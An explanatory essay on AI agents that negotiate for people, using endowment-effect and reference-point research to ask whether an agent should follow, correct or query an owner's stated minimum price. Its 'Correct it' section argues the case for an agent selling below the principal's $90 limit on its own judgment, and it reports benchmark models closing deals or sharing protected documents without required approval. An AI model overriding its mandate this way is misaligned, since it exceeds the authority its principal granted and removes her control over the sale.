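# AI agents that negotiate for people whose prices depend on ownership and framing

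## What a negotiating agent needs to know, and why its principal may be unable to say it

Delegated negotiation is bargaining through a representative. Estate agents, lawyers and purchasing managers have long negotiated for other people, and AI systems built on language models can now do the same. A negotiating agent is an AI system with authority to make and accept offers for the person it buys or sells for, who is called the principal. The mandate is the instructions and price limits that the principal gives the agent.

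The most important number in a mandate is the reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. It is the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. Suppose the seller of a desk would accept as little as $50 and a buyer would pay as much as $80. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away, and the deal divides the $30 surplus between them. At $70, the seller gets $20 and the buyer gets $10. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, no price suits both and they should walk away. An agent therefore needs its principal's reservation price to know when to walk away and how well it is doing.

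### The standard payoff

Research on automated negotiation usually turns this into two formulas. For a deal at price *p*,

buyer's payoff = buyer's reservation price − *p*

seller's payoff = *p* − seller's reservation price

and both payoffs are zero if there is no deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, use exactly these payoffs in TERMS-Bench, a benchmark for language models that bargain over a single price. The model plays buyer or seller and trades offers with a simulated counterpart for a limited number of rounds. It has to work out the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance from the prices and messages it receives. It does not have to work out its own reservation price, because the researchers hand it over at the start as a hard limit. In a third of the 1,800 episodes the two limits do not overlap, and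 the right result is no deal.

The test covered thirteen models, most of them from 2026. When a deal was possible, all but the weakest model reached one more than 90% of the time. The share of the available surplus they won varied much more, averaging 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and 19% for the older GPT-4o-mini. No model committed a critical violation, such as accepting a price worse than its reservation price, in more than about 2% of episodes, and the models almost never made a deal when none was acceptable to both sides. An agent of this kind will respect the limit it is given, so it is important to set that limit correctly.

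Zhang and colleagues trace the assumption to the economics of bargaining, where each side has a private reservation value. "Private" means that the other side cannot see the value. Economists who build such models assume that each party knows its own.

### Tokens, mugs and chocolate bars

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, used coffee mugs to test whether people have such a number for an ordinary object. They began with a control in which 44 students at Cornell University traded tokens. Each student certainly had a number for a token, because a form stated what the experimenter would pay that student for one. The amounts differed from person to person. Half the students held tokens and half could buy them. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

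Then the experimenters gave a mug, which cost $6 at the campus bookstore, to every second student and ran four more markets under the same rules. Seating rather than taste decided who got a mug, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each market. The four markets produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) explain why in their later summary, *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay more than $2.25 to $2.75. The students saw the market price after every round, but the owners' and buyers' prices did not converge.

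Sellers often do well by asking for more than they would take, so Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested whether the owners were only haggling. They ran another version with 59 students in which they drew the price at random from a list. An owner who would take $4 but writes down $6 cannot push the price up, and she misses a sale she wanted if the draw falls in between. The median selling price was still $5.75 and the median buying price $2.25.

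One of the experiments comes closer to what a negotiating agent does, because 35 pairs of students bargained face to face. One student in each pair held a ticket worth $3 to the holder and $5 to the partner. Twenty-nine pairs struck a deal, at an average price of $4.09. The partner had also won a large Swiss chocolate bar in a simple game beforehand, and could then sell it to the ticket holder. Because a game had decided who got the bars, 17 or 18 sales were expected. Only seven took place, even though the ticket sales had left the would-be buyers with more cash than the owners.

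TERMS-Bench gives the agent the item's value in every episode. People who sell their own belongings through an agent will mostly bring it items with no given value, and the price they ask may depend on the fact that they own the item.

### Three prices for one mug

Owners in the markets asked for much more than buyers offered. This could have been because owners were reluctant to part with a mug, or because buyers were reluctant to part with money. To find out which, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler added a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and paid nothing. For each price on a list, choosers said whether they would rather receive a mug or that sum. The researchers ran this experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University and again with 117 at the University of British Columbia, the second time leaving the price tags on the mugs.

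| Group | Starts with | Decides at each price | Median, 77 students | Median, 117 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | a mug | keep the mug or sell it | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | neither | receive a mug or receive the money | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | own money | buy a mug or keep the money | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Each row corresponds to a named price. The selling price, or willingness to accept (WTA), is the least an owner will take to give a thing up. The buying price, or willingness to pay (WTP), is the most a non-owner will pay to get it. The choice price is the amount of money at which someone who has neither is indifferent between receiving the thing and receiving the money.

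The middle row is a problem for the standard payoff. Sellers and choosers face the same outcomes. At a price of $5, either goes home with a mug or with $5, and being in one group rather than the other makes no one richer or poorer. Yet the median seller wanted about twice as much as the median chooser, or more.

### Four things that are easy to run together

The selling-buying gap is the amount by which the selling price exceeds the buying price for the same thing, whatever the cause. The endowment effect is the part of that gap that ownership itself causes, though Kahneman and colleagues use the term for the whole pattern. Comparing sellers with choosers gives a rough estimate of ownership's part. The difference between their prices accounts for $4.00 of the $4.25 gap in the first experiment and $3.50 of the $5.00 gap in the second. These are medians of fairly small groups, so the exact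 shares are not very reliable, but most of the gap seems to be on the seller's side.

One proposed explanation for the effect is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on the person's reference point, the state they compare it with. A seller's reference point includes the mug, so going home without it is a loss, whereas a chooser who goes home without one only misses a gain. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, George Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class of 63 and later offered everyone a pen or two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% preferred the pen, compared with 24% of the rest, although the owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the others had. This fits loss aversion, since owning the pen seems to have made it harder to give up without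 making it more attractive.

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as role, wording or a first number, that changes people's answers but not the possible outcomes. Frames can work even when nobody owns anything yet. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper car insurance policy that limited their right to sue and a more expensive one that did not. New Jersey made the cheaper policy the default, and Pennsylvania the more expensive one. When researchers presented each scheme to a different group of subjects, 23% of those who saw the New Jersey version bought the full right to sue, and 53% of those who saw the Pennsylvania version kept it. By the same definition, "seller" and "chooser" are two frames for one decision, and a mandate form with a field for the owner's minimum price already uses the seller frame.

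### What ordinary economics allows

Standard theory allows selling and buying prices to differ. An owner is richer than a non-owner by the thing she owns, and richer people will pay more for most things. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that when the thing has no good substitute, the gap can be large without any loss aversion, because losing the only one is irreparable and can matter much more than gaining another.

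For a mug, neither will do. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, use a relation due to Robert Sugden to show why. Take someone with no mug but with extra cash equal to her selling price. By the definition of a selling price she is exactly as well off as if she had the mug and no extra cash, so she would hand over all of that cash to get the mug. If ownership leaves her tastes alone, then, her selling price is simply what she would pay if she were richer by that amount, and the whole gap has to come from the extra wealth. To a first approximation,

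rise in buying price per extra dollar of income ≈ 1 − WTP/WTA

For the 77 students, the medians give 1 − 2.87/7.12, or about 0.60. To explain the gap, each extra dollar of income would have to raise what a student will pay for a mug by 60 cents. Horowitz and McConnell use the example of a selling price twice the buying price, which is common for mugs and sweets. Someone who won $100 in a lottery would then spend $50 more on mugs, which nobody does. The choosers rule out this explanation more directly, because they had the same wealth and substitutes as the sellers, and their price was still at most half the sellers' price.

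People also ask more to sell than they would pay to buy for many goods besides mugs. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies of goods from chocolates to hunting permits and found a mean ratio of selling to buying price of about 7 and a median of 2.6. Experiments with real money gave ratios no different from hypothetical questions, and methods that reward honest answers gave higher ratios. The ratio was lower the more the good resembled money. But Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found an endowment effect among 4,000 US adults even for lotteries with cash prizes. Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is and what causes it, as Ericson and Fuster (2014) recount in *The Endowment Effect*.

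### The bicycle

Suppose someone is selling a used bicycle through a negotiating agent. When the agent asks for her selling price, the least she would take, she says $90. If she had owned no bicycle and had been offered a choice between this one and cash, she would have been indifferent between the bicycle and $60. If she had seen it for sale, she would have paid at most $40.

The figures are invented, but the ratio of 2.25 between the highest and the lowest is fairly modest for this literature. They also simplify by giving one person all three prices, when in the mug experiments each price came from a different group. An agent that knew one of her prices could not calculate the others from a fixed ratio. In two studies that Horowitz and McConnell cite, the correlation between selling and buying prices was only 0.35 and 0.24.

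The bicycle is also the kind of good for which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expect an endowment effect, because its owner bought it to use and cannot easily replace it with an identical one. They expect no such effect for goods held for resale, so an agent selling the same model for a bicycle shop could use the standard payoff unchanged.

Suppose a buyer offers the owner's agent $70. The owner's payoff from accepting is −$20 with a reservation price of $90, +$10 with $60, and +$30 with $40. TERMS-Bench would record the same acceptance as a critical violation in the first case and as a successful deal in the other two. A skilled agent might raise the offer to $75 or $80, but that would not solve the problem, because every offer between $60 and $90 is a loss by the price the owner stated and a gain by the price she would have given as a chooser.

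If the agent refuses the offer, the owner keeps the bicycle, though she would have chosen $70 over it if she didn't already own it. If the agent accepts, she loses a bicycle she said she wouldn't sell for less than $90. The agent has the authority to accept, but should it?

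## How ownership and expectation enter a valuation

In one family of economic models, the owner values the bicycle the same throughout, and her three prices differ because she compares the outcome with a different starting point each time. An agent that relied on such a model could infer this value from the $90 she stated, if it also knew enough about her.

### One value, three prices

In standard theory, a person's ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on what she starts with. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) formalized loss aversion in a theory of choice where moving the reference point can reverse that ranking.

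A theory of gains and losses alone leaves out the use the owner gets from the bicycle. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, therefore add two parts together:

total utility = consumption value + gain-loss utility

Consumption value is what an outcome is worth to a person regardless of what she compares it with. Gain-loss utility is the pleasure or pain she gets from the comparison. A gain worth *x* adds η*x*, and a loss worth *x* subtracts ηλ*x*. The weight η (eta) sets how much gains and losses matter relative to consumption value, and λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. With λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. With λ = 1 or η = 0, the model predicts the same choices as standard theory.

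The person compares each good separately. Someone who sells a bicycle registers the loss of a bicycle and a gain of money. If she netted the two first, she would sell at any price above the bicycle's consumption value, and there would be no endowment effect.

*Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) derives the three prices from this model. Let *v* be the bicycle's consumption value in dollars, and let the reference point be whatever the person has now.

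A seller has the bicycle. Keeping it gives her *v*, with no gain or loss. Selling at price *p* gives her *p* in consumption value, a gain of η*p* on the money and a loss of ηλ*v* on the bicycle. She is indifferent when *v* = *p* + η*p* − ηλ*v*, so

selling price = *v*(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

A buyer has only her money. Walking away gives her zero. Buying gives her *v* + η*v* for the bicycle and costs her *p* + ηλ*p*, because now the money is the loss. Setting the total to zero gives

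buying price = *v*(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

A chooser starts with neither the good nor the money, so she counts either one as a gain. She compares *v* + η*v* from the good with *p* + η*p* from the money. The factor 1 + η cancels, so her choice price is *v*.

With *v* = 60, η = 1 and λ = 2, the selling price is 60 × 3/2 = $90, the buying price is 60 × 2/3 = $40, and the choice price is $60. The $70 offer looks bad to the owner because keeping the bicycle is worth 60 to her, while selling is worth 70 + 70 − 120 = 20. Without the gain-loss terms, selling would be worth 70 and keeping the bicycle 60, so she would sell.

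η and λ affect these prices only through the fraction *k* = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), which is 1.5 here. The selling price is *k* times *v*, and the buying price is *v* divided by *k*. Setting η = 0.5 and λ = 2.5 would give the same three prices, so an agent that only needs to price the bicycle can estimate *k* without estimating η and λ separately.

### Is money a loss too?

If the same *k* applies to the bicycle and to money, the ratio of the selling price to the choice price should equal the ratio of the choice price to the buying price. For the bicycle both ratios are 1.5, because the example was built that way. The mug experiments fit less well. The two ratios were about 2.3 and 1.1 among the 77 students, and 2.0 and 1.75 among the 117 students. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that researchers took the early pattern as a sign that people feel little or no loss aversion over money. The second experiment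 supports that reading much less than the first does.

In *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion* (2005), Novemsky and Kahneman proposed that the pattern arises because people feel no loss aversion for things they give up as intended, which usually includes money spent on a purchase. In the formulas, λ becomes 1 for money and stays at 2 for the bicycle. Tversky and Kahneman's version allows this because each good can have its own λ. The buying price rises to *v*, and the bicycle's three prices become $90, $60 and $60. Loss aversion would then be much less of a concern for a buyer's agent than for a seller's. Ariely, Huber and Wertenbroch (2005) urged caution because some of the new evidence came from trades that happened only with some probability, unlike ordinary commerce. They also proposed that emotional attachment determines the extent to which parting with an item is a loss. On that view,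 two owners of identical bicycles could need different values of λ.

Kőszegi and Rabin have another explanation for why intended spending doesn't feel like a loss. The buyer expected to spend the money, so she doesn't compare the outcome with still having it.

### When the owner already counts on a sale

In their model, the reference point is what a person recently believed would happen. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if she earned less the year before. Someone who misses a concert she had planned to attend feels a loss, though she never owned anything. Most laboratory experiments can't separate the effect of ownership from that of expectation, because a student who has just received a mug has every reason to expect to keep it.

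They come apart for an owner who has made up her mind to sell. Suppose she has already ordered a new bicycle and counts on getting $70 for the old one. Her reference point is now no bicycle and $70. Selling at $70 brings no gain or loss, so it is worth 70. Keeping the bicycle is worth 60 + 60 − 140 = −20, because the bicycle is a pleasant surprise and the missing $70 is a loss. In general she goes through with the sale whenever

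*p* ≥ *v*(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

which is $40, the formula for the buying price. The minimum is the same if the buyer lets her down and offers less than the $70. She will be disappointed by $50, but she would miss the money even more if she kept the bicycle, and the disappointment over the $70 drops out of the comparison.

Conversely, a buyer who expects to get the bicycle, and to pay whatever price she finds, would experience walking away as losing the bicycle. So she will pay up to *v*(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), or $90.

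| Person | Counts on | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | keeping the bicycle | sells from $90 |
| Owner | selling it | sells from $40 |
| Buyer | keeping her money | pays up to $40 |
| Buyer | owning the bicycle | pays up to $90 |

A model based on expectations easily accounts for the bicycle shop. A merchant expects to sell her stock, so she counts a failed sale as a loss of money but doesn't count a completed sale as the loss of a bicycle. A model based on current ownership needs an extra rule to exempt goods held for resale.

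Kőszegi and Rabin base the reference point on recent beliefs, meaning those held from the moment a person first focuses on the decision until shortly before the outcome. They write that someone who learns a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel its absence as a loss five minutes later. Whoever applies the model must judge when the person first focused on the decision. Keeping the bicycle is probably still the reference point for an owner who opened a selling app ten minutes ago, but it may not be for one who has spent a month clearing out the garage.

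### Plans that confirm themselves

The owner's expectations also depend on what she thinks she will do. If she expects to keep the bicycle, her minimum is $90, so she refuses the $70 offer. If she expects to sell, her minimum is $40, so she accepts it. Either way, she does what she expected, and the same is true at any price between $40 and $90. Below $40 she keeps the bicycle whatever she expected, and above $90 she sells it.

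Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if a person who expects to carry it out then wants to do so. If there are several, they assume she picks the one that leaves her best off, called the preferred personal equilibrium. This is easy to find when the price is certain, because a plan that goes as expected brings no gains or losses, leaving only consumption value. Planning to sell gives her 70 and planning to keep gives her 60, so her preferred plan is to sell, as it would be at any price above $60.

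The choice price, which came from a hypothetical person who owned no bicycle, is therefore also the price at which the loss-averse owner herself would sell if she could settle on a plan beforehand. But this result assumes that she makes a plan, and an owner who types her minimum into a form may not have made one.

It also assumes that she knows the offer in advance, whereas someone who advertises a bicycle doesn't know whether a buyer will turn up. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *q* of an offer good enough that she is sure to take it, and otherwise expects to keep the bicycle. Then a lower offer arrives that she hadn't planned for. Her reference point is a mixture, and she weighs the new offer against both possibilities in proportion to their probability. With the same η, λ and *v* as before, she accepts from

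60 × (3 − *q*)/(2 + *q*)

dollars. That is $90 when she sees no chance of a sale, about $83 when she sees a 10% chance, $60 at even odds and about $43 at 90%. Her feelings about the bicycle are constant throughout. An owner who fills in her mandate on a hopeful day would state a lower minimum than on a gloomy one.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a shopper will pay more for a pair of shoes the more likely she thought she was to get them, which they call the attachment effect. The comparison effect works against it. A buyer who expected a low price feels a higher one as a loss, so learning that prices are lower can reduce the most she will pay. For example, a buyer who was sure of getting a bicycle for $45 will pay up to $75, while one who was sure of paying $75 will pay up to $85.

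### Pleasure and pain at the terms of a deal

People also refuse deals that would leave them better off because the price seems unfair. In 1985 Thaler, one of the economists behind the mug markets, accounted for this by splitting the value of a purchase into two parts. Acquisition utility is what the thing is worth to the buyer minus its price, and transaction utility is the pleasure or pain of paying less or more than a price the buyer regards as normal. He asked people to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a beer, and to name the most they would pay for it. The median answer was $2.65 if the friend was going to a fancy resort hotel and $1.50 if he was going to a run-down grocery, although the beer was the same and they would drink it on the beach either way.

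A seller can have transaction utility too. Suppose an owner with no loss aversion values her bicycle at $60 but thinks $85 is a fair price for one like it, and each dollar below $85 causes her a dollar's worth of annoyance. Selling at *p* is then worth *p* − (85 − *p*) to her, which exceeds $60 only if *p* is above $72.50. She would therefore refuse $70, even though she has no special attachment to the bicycle.

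Annoyance at an unfair price resembles a disappointed expectation, but it affects the owner's minimum differently. An owner who had counted on $85 misses the money whether she sells for less or keeps the bicycle, so the missing money can't be a reason to refuse. Annoyance at an unfair price arises only if she takes the deal, so she can avoid it by refusing. An agent told "I was hoping for $85" needs to know which she means, because a disappointed owner may accept $50 while one who thinks the price is unfair would turn down $70.

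### Do expectations really set the reference point?

Laboratory tests of the idea have had mixed results. In the best-known test, reported in *Expectations as Endowments*, Marzilli Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people a mug and told them they had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Those with a 10% chance would almost certainly go home with the mug, so they should come to expect that and want to keep it. As predicted, 77% of them chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance.

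But that version had only 45 participants, and an earlier one with 63 found the opposite, with 38% and 71% keeping the mug. *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (Heffetz, 2018) recounts the likely reason. In the later version, everyone watched a coin decide who got which chance. In the earlier one, nobody knew that the chances were random, so people who were almost barred from swapping may have concluded that the mug was the worse item. That explanation is sensible, but such a large reversal from such a small change gives little reason for confidence in the effect.

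In a second experiment in the same paper, people named the least they would accept for an item. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment of Marzilli Ericson and Fuster's with 262 people instead of the original 112. The effect was 69% as large as in the original, with a p-value of 0.055, so the replication narrowly failed by the usual 5% criterion. Because the effect was in the same direction, the result is still weak evidence for the theory.

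A larger pair of experiments, with 560 people in total, is harder to dismiss. Heffetz and John List gave each person a mug or a pen by coin toss, told them the chance of a swap, and quizzed them to check that they understood. People with more reason to expect to keep their item were, if anything, slightly less attached to it. That difference could have been chance, but the data ruled out an effect in the predicted direction as large as the 34 points found in the mug-and-pen test. The item people received did affect which one they chose.

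Heffetz wondered whether participants had held the correct beliefs but not yet absorbed them. In two further experiments with 480 people, he had some participants roll a die 18 times and colour in a box for each result, to give them a feel for the odds that their own choice would count. Their choices moved towards the theory's prediction. In two experiments on paid work with another 247 people, similar exercises had no clear effect. If Heffetz is right, telling an owner that her bicycle has an 80% chance of selling won't change her minimum price much until she starts to feel that she will probably part with it.

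In *Randomizing Endowments*, Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019) told some people that they might have to swap their item whatever they chose. This should loosen their attachment to the item, since they can no longer count on keeping it. The researchers found tentative support for this prediction among 930 subjects, but the result was sensitive to small changes in the design.

### People who weigh gains more than losses

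All these tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse, and the most recent experiment suggests that this assumption was the problem. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, began by measuring each person's λ. They gave each of 1,024 people in Bonn one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, then asked how much they liked and wanted each object and which they would rather keep. People whose preference for the object they happened to receive was stronger than average got a high λ. Everyone then received an object from a different pair and could keep it or swap it. Some people had a free choice, and others faced a 50% chance of a forced swap.

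On average, the threat of a forced swap had no effect. With or without it, 38% of subjects chose to swap, whereas half would have done so with no endowment effect. But people's reactions varied with their λ, the weight they gave losses relative to gains. By the study's estimates, the threat made someone with a λ of 2 about 10 percentage points more likely to swap and someone with a λ of 0.5 about 23 points less likely. The theory predicts these opposite reactions, because people with a λ below 1 are gain-seeking, meaning they weigh gains more than losses. About a quarter of the subjects were gain-seeking. Lottery studies that Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite put the share at 22% in laboratories and as high as 59% in the general population.

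This helps explain the mixed record. In *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, an earlier version of the same study, Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) calculated that an experiment needs about 2,250 people to detect the average effect reliably, because the opposite reactions partly cancel. That is far more people than any earlier test had.

The theory still doesn't fit all the results. It predicts that the effect of a forced swap changes sign at a λ of 1, but the change came nearer 1.5. In a companion experiment on paid work, with 500 students, gain-seekers reacted in the same direction as everyone else, but less strongly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that current ownership, attention and other influences probably matter too. Expectations seem to be part of the reference point for many people, but an agent would be rash to assume that its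 principal's minimum price falls from $90 to $40 as a sale becomes likely.

Gain-seekers are a more immediate problem for an agent. If the bicycle owner's λ is 0.5, with *v* still 60 and η still 1, she would sell for $45 but, without a bicycle, would pay $80 for one, which reverses the usual gap between selling and buying prices. An agent that marked down every seller's stated price to allow for loss aversion would move hers further from $60. At $70, she would not carry out either plan, because she prefers to sell the bicycle if she expects to keep it and to keep it if she expects to sell it.

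### What a stated $90 leaves open

To get from a stated price to a choice price, an agent needs the consumption value *v*, the loss aversion λ and the reference point. The owner has given it one number. All of the owners below would state a minimum of $90, taking η as 1:

| λ | Counts on | Consumption value *v* | Selling at $70, measured against *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | keeping the bicycle | $45 | $25 better |
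| 2 | keeping the bicycle | $60 | $10 better |
| 1 | either | $90 | $20 worse |
| 0.5 | keeping the bicycle | $120 | $50 worse |
| 2 | selling the bicycle | $135 | $65 worse |

Each owner in the table is telling the truth, but honesty doesn't remove the effect of expectations. The mug experiments drew a price at random to give people a reason to answer honestly, and Kőszegi and Rabin point out that this method should itself produce different answers depending on what people expect.

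An agent may know how an owner invests or gambles, but λ estimated from those choices seems to be a poor guide to her λ elsewhere. In the experiment on paid work, Campos-Mercade and colleagues also measured λ from choices between lotteries. The correlation between a person's two values was only 0.09, and the lottery value didn't predict how she reacted to a change in expectations. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between different measures, which are stronger but still give only a rough guide to pricing one person's bicycle.

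The Bonn study shows how hard it is to separate loss aversion (λ) from taste (*v*), because someone who prefers the thermos she was given may be loss-averse or may like thermoses. Three statements about one pair of objects were too few to estimate both, so the researchers assumed that everyone shared the same relative values and then checked the result on a second pair. They concede that their estimates could still classify a gain-seeker with strong tastes as loss-averse. An agent selling a single bicycle has no second pair of objects on which to check its estimate of the owner's loss aversion.

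A second price from the same owner would narrow the range of possible values for *v*. Suppose she also says that she would have paid at most $40. If the same *k* applies to bicycles and money, *v* is the square root of 90 × 40, which is $60. If Novemsky and Kahneman are right that people don't treat intended spending as a loss, *v* is $40. As long as *v* is the right measure and she gave both prices as someone who expects nothing to change, she should sell at $70 in either case, but at $50 only if *v* is $40.

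## Three views of what the agent should do: follow, correct or settle it with the principal

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether *v*, the value that remains once loss aversion is removed, is the right measure of what is good for the owner, and therefore about how her agent should respond to the $70 offer. The agent could follow her stated price of $90 and refuse, correct that price to $60 and sell, or treat her price as unsettled and ask her. The arguments for each option come mostly from writing about pollution, medical treatment and public spending, where a government or a doctor decides. They sometimes fit poorly when extended to an AI agent that sells someone's bicycle.

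### Follow the price she stated

Jack Knetsch, one of the economists behind the mug markets, gives the most direct defence of the $90. Knetsch (2007), in *Biased Valuations, Damage Assessments, and Policy Choices*, begins by saying that economists generally agree that gains and losses need different measures. A gain is valued at the most people would pay for it, and a loss at the least they would accept to bear it, because that sum leaves them indifferent between taking the money with the loss and having neither.

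The other premise is that the owner's reference point includes her bicycle. Parting with it is therefore a loss, her $90 selling price measures that loss, and $70 would leave $20 of it uncompensated. On this argument, the $60 measures how much someone without a bicycle would mind not having one. The owner has one, so the $60 isn't a corrected version of her $90.

Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012), in *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure*, write about public policy and give the example of motorists stuck behind an overturned truck. Officials would normally value clearing the road at what the motorists would pay to have it cleared, which treats the blocked road as normal and the open road as a gain. But the motorists probably think of the open road as normal. If so, the right figure is the compensation they would want for leaving the road blocked, which could be several times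 higher. The choice of measure can reverse a decision. An analysis based on willingness to pay suggested that controlling air pollution around Los Angeles might cost more than it was worth, and Knetsch and colleagues think that measuring compensation instead might well have given a different answer.

The same reasoning limits how far an agent can rely on a stated price, because the reference point isn't always what a person has now. If the owner already thinks of the bicycle as gone, still having it is a gain, and Knetsch and colleagues would measure giving it up by what she would pay to keep it, about $40 in the example. They also make the usual exception for goods held for trade. Their argument supports the $90 only if she counts on keeping the bicycle, and someone who has just listed it for sale is a borderline case.

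A legal argument for following the stated price avoids this difficulty. Under American agency law, a representative must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority she has granted and obey her lawful instructions. The owner is free to sell or not, and the agent can commit her to a sale only because she authorized it to do so at prices of $90 and above. A sale at $70 is outside that authority, even if it would be good for her. The agent doesn't need to know why she set the limit at $90 or think the limit wise.

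These rules were developed for human representatives. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) extends them to language models with a benchmark that checks whether a negotiating agent meets five legal duties to a simulated principal. The 17 open-weight models tested made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. Of all the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty, such as keeping the principal's secrets.

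The benchmark counts a deal as disloyal if it is worse than the principal's current limit, so an agent that is loyal in this sense never sells below the limit. If loyalty instead means serving the principal's interests, it might conflict with obedience. An obedient agent can't sell the bicycle for $70, but a loyal one might if the bicycle is really worth only $60 to her.

The main objection to following the owner's $90 price for her bicycle is that she may be unable to defend it. In *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*, a 1993 law review article, Hoffman and Spitzer recall a class that the law professor Robert Ellickson taught in 1975. He asked his students the least they would accept for their own annotated casebook, and then the most they would pay to get it back from a lost-and-found office. Most wanted far more to sell it. When Ellickson asked why someone who would pay only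 a dollar or two to recover the book wouldn't sell it for less than five or ten, the students could only say that the two situations seemed quite different. If the bicycle's owner can say no more than that about the $30 gap between her selling price and her choice price, losing a sale over it seems to serve her poorly.

A defender of the stated price can reply that the situations differ because the seller does own the bicycle, and that she doesn't owe her agent a justification. If the agent may ignore her limit whenever it finds her reasons weak, the limit won't protect her when she needs it. An obedient agent can refuse the $70, tell her about the offer and let her lower the limit if she wants to.

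### Correct it

The best-developed method of correction comes from medicine. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a way to choose for someone whose answers conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, and illustrate it with a physician who has to pick a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments, but they conflict.

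Researchers use two standard questions to measure how good a state of health is, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In the first, they name a state, such as life with chronic pain, and ask for the probability *p* at which a gamble between full health (with probability *p*) and death is exactly as good as living in that state for certain. In standard theory, *p* is the utility of that state. In the second, they name the gamble and ask which certain state is as good. A patient who answered 90% for chronic pain should answer "chronic pain" when offered the 90% gamble, but people usually name a better state.

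Bleichrodt and colleagues put this down to loss aversion. When the question names a certain state, people take that state as their reference point. The gamble then threatens something they feel they have, so they insist on a high probability of full health. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model to the person's answers that includes utilities, a loss-aversion parameter λ and parameters for the way people distort probabilities.
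2. Keep the utilities, and set λ and the probability parameters to 1, where they have no effect.
3. Make the choice that the resulting model recommends.

In an experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between the two kinds of question. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, accepts this as evidence that loss aversion caused the discrepancies, but not that the corrected figures are the patients' true utilities, because that depends on how one defines true utility.

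The same argument applies to the bicycle. A good decision for the owner should depend on what she ends up with, not on how someone described the options. Part of her $90 price exists only because the form called her a seller, and her agent can estimate that part and remove it. If λ is 2 and η is 1, as before, setting λ to 1 lowers the price to $60, so the agent accepts $70. A week later she will have $70 and no bicycle, like a chooser who took the money. An agent that corrects her price assumes that by then she will care about what she has, not about having once had a bicycle to lose.

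Bleichrodt and colleagues are more cautious than this version of their argument. They correct for loss aversion only where the difference between a gain and a loss is purely framing. That difference is plausibly just framing in survey questions about imaginary illnesses, because the respondent has neither option. It is less clearly so for the owner, who has ridden the bicycle and will see the empty space in the garage. They also attribute the inconsistencies to "deficiencies in our measurement instruments" rather than to anyone's irrationality. In the owner's case, the deficiency would be a badly designed mandate form.

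Correction is also their second choice. They prefer interactive sessions in which an interviewer points out conflicting answers and the client reconsiders them, and they recommend the corrected figures only where such sessions aren't possible. An owner with a phone can be consulted, unlike an unconscious patient. Their method is the best known for correcting prices, and their advice implies that her agent should talk to her first if it can reach her before the offer expires.

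### Is there a truer price to find?

Infante and colleagues object that there may be no consistent preferences for a correction to recover. They call this approach "preference purification" and find it in much of behavioural economics, including Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's work on nudges. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. The economist then tries to identify the undistorted preferences. They point out that no psychological theory explains how the inner agent would come to have consistent preferences.

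In the mug experiment, for example, sellers, who had been given a mug, valued it twice as highly as choosers, who were only offered one. Being given the mug is hardly a good reason for that difference, so the two prices do look inconsistent. But the inconsistency can't show whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' too low. Setting the loss-aversion coefficient λ to 1 assumes the choosers' price was right.

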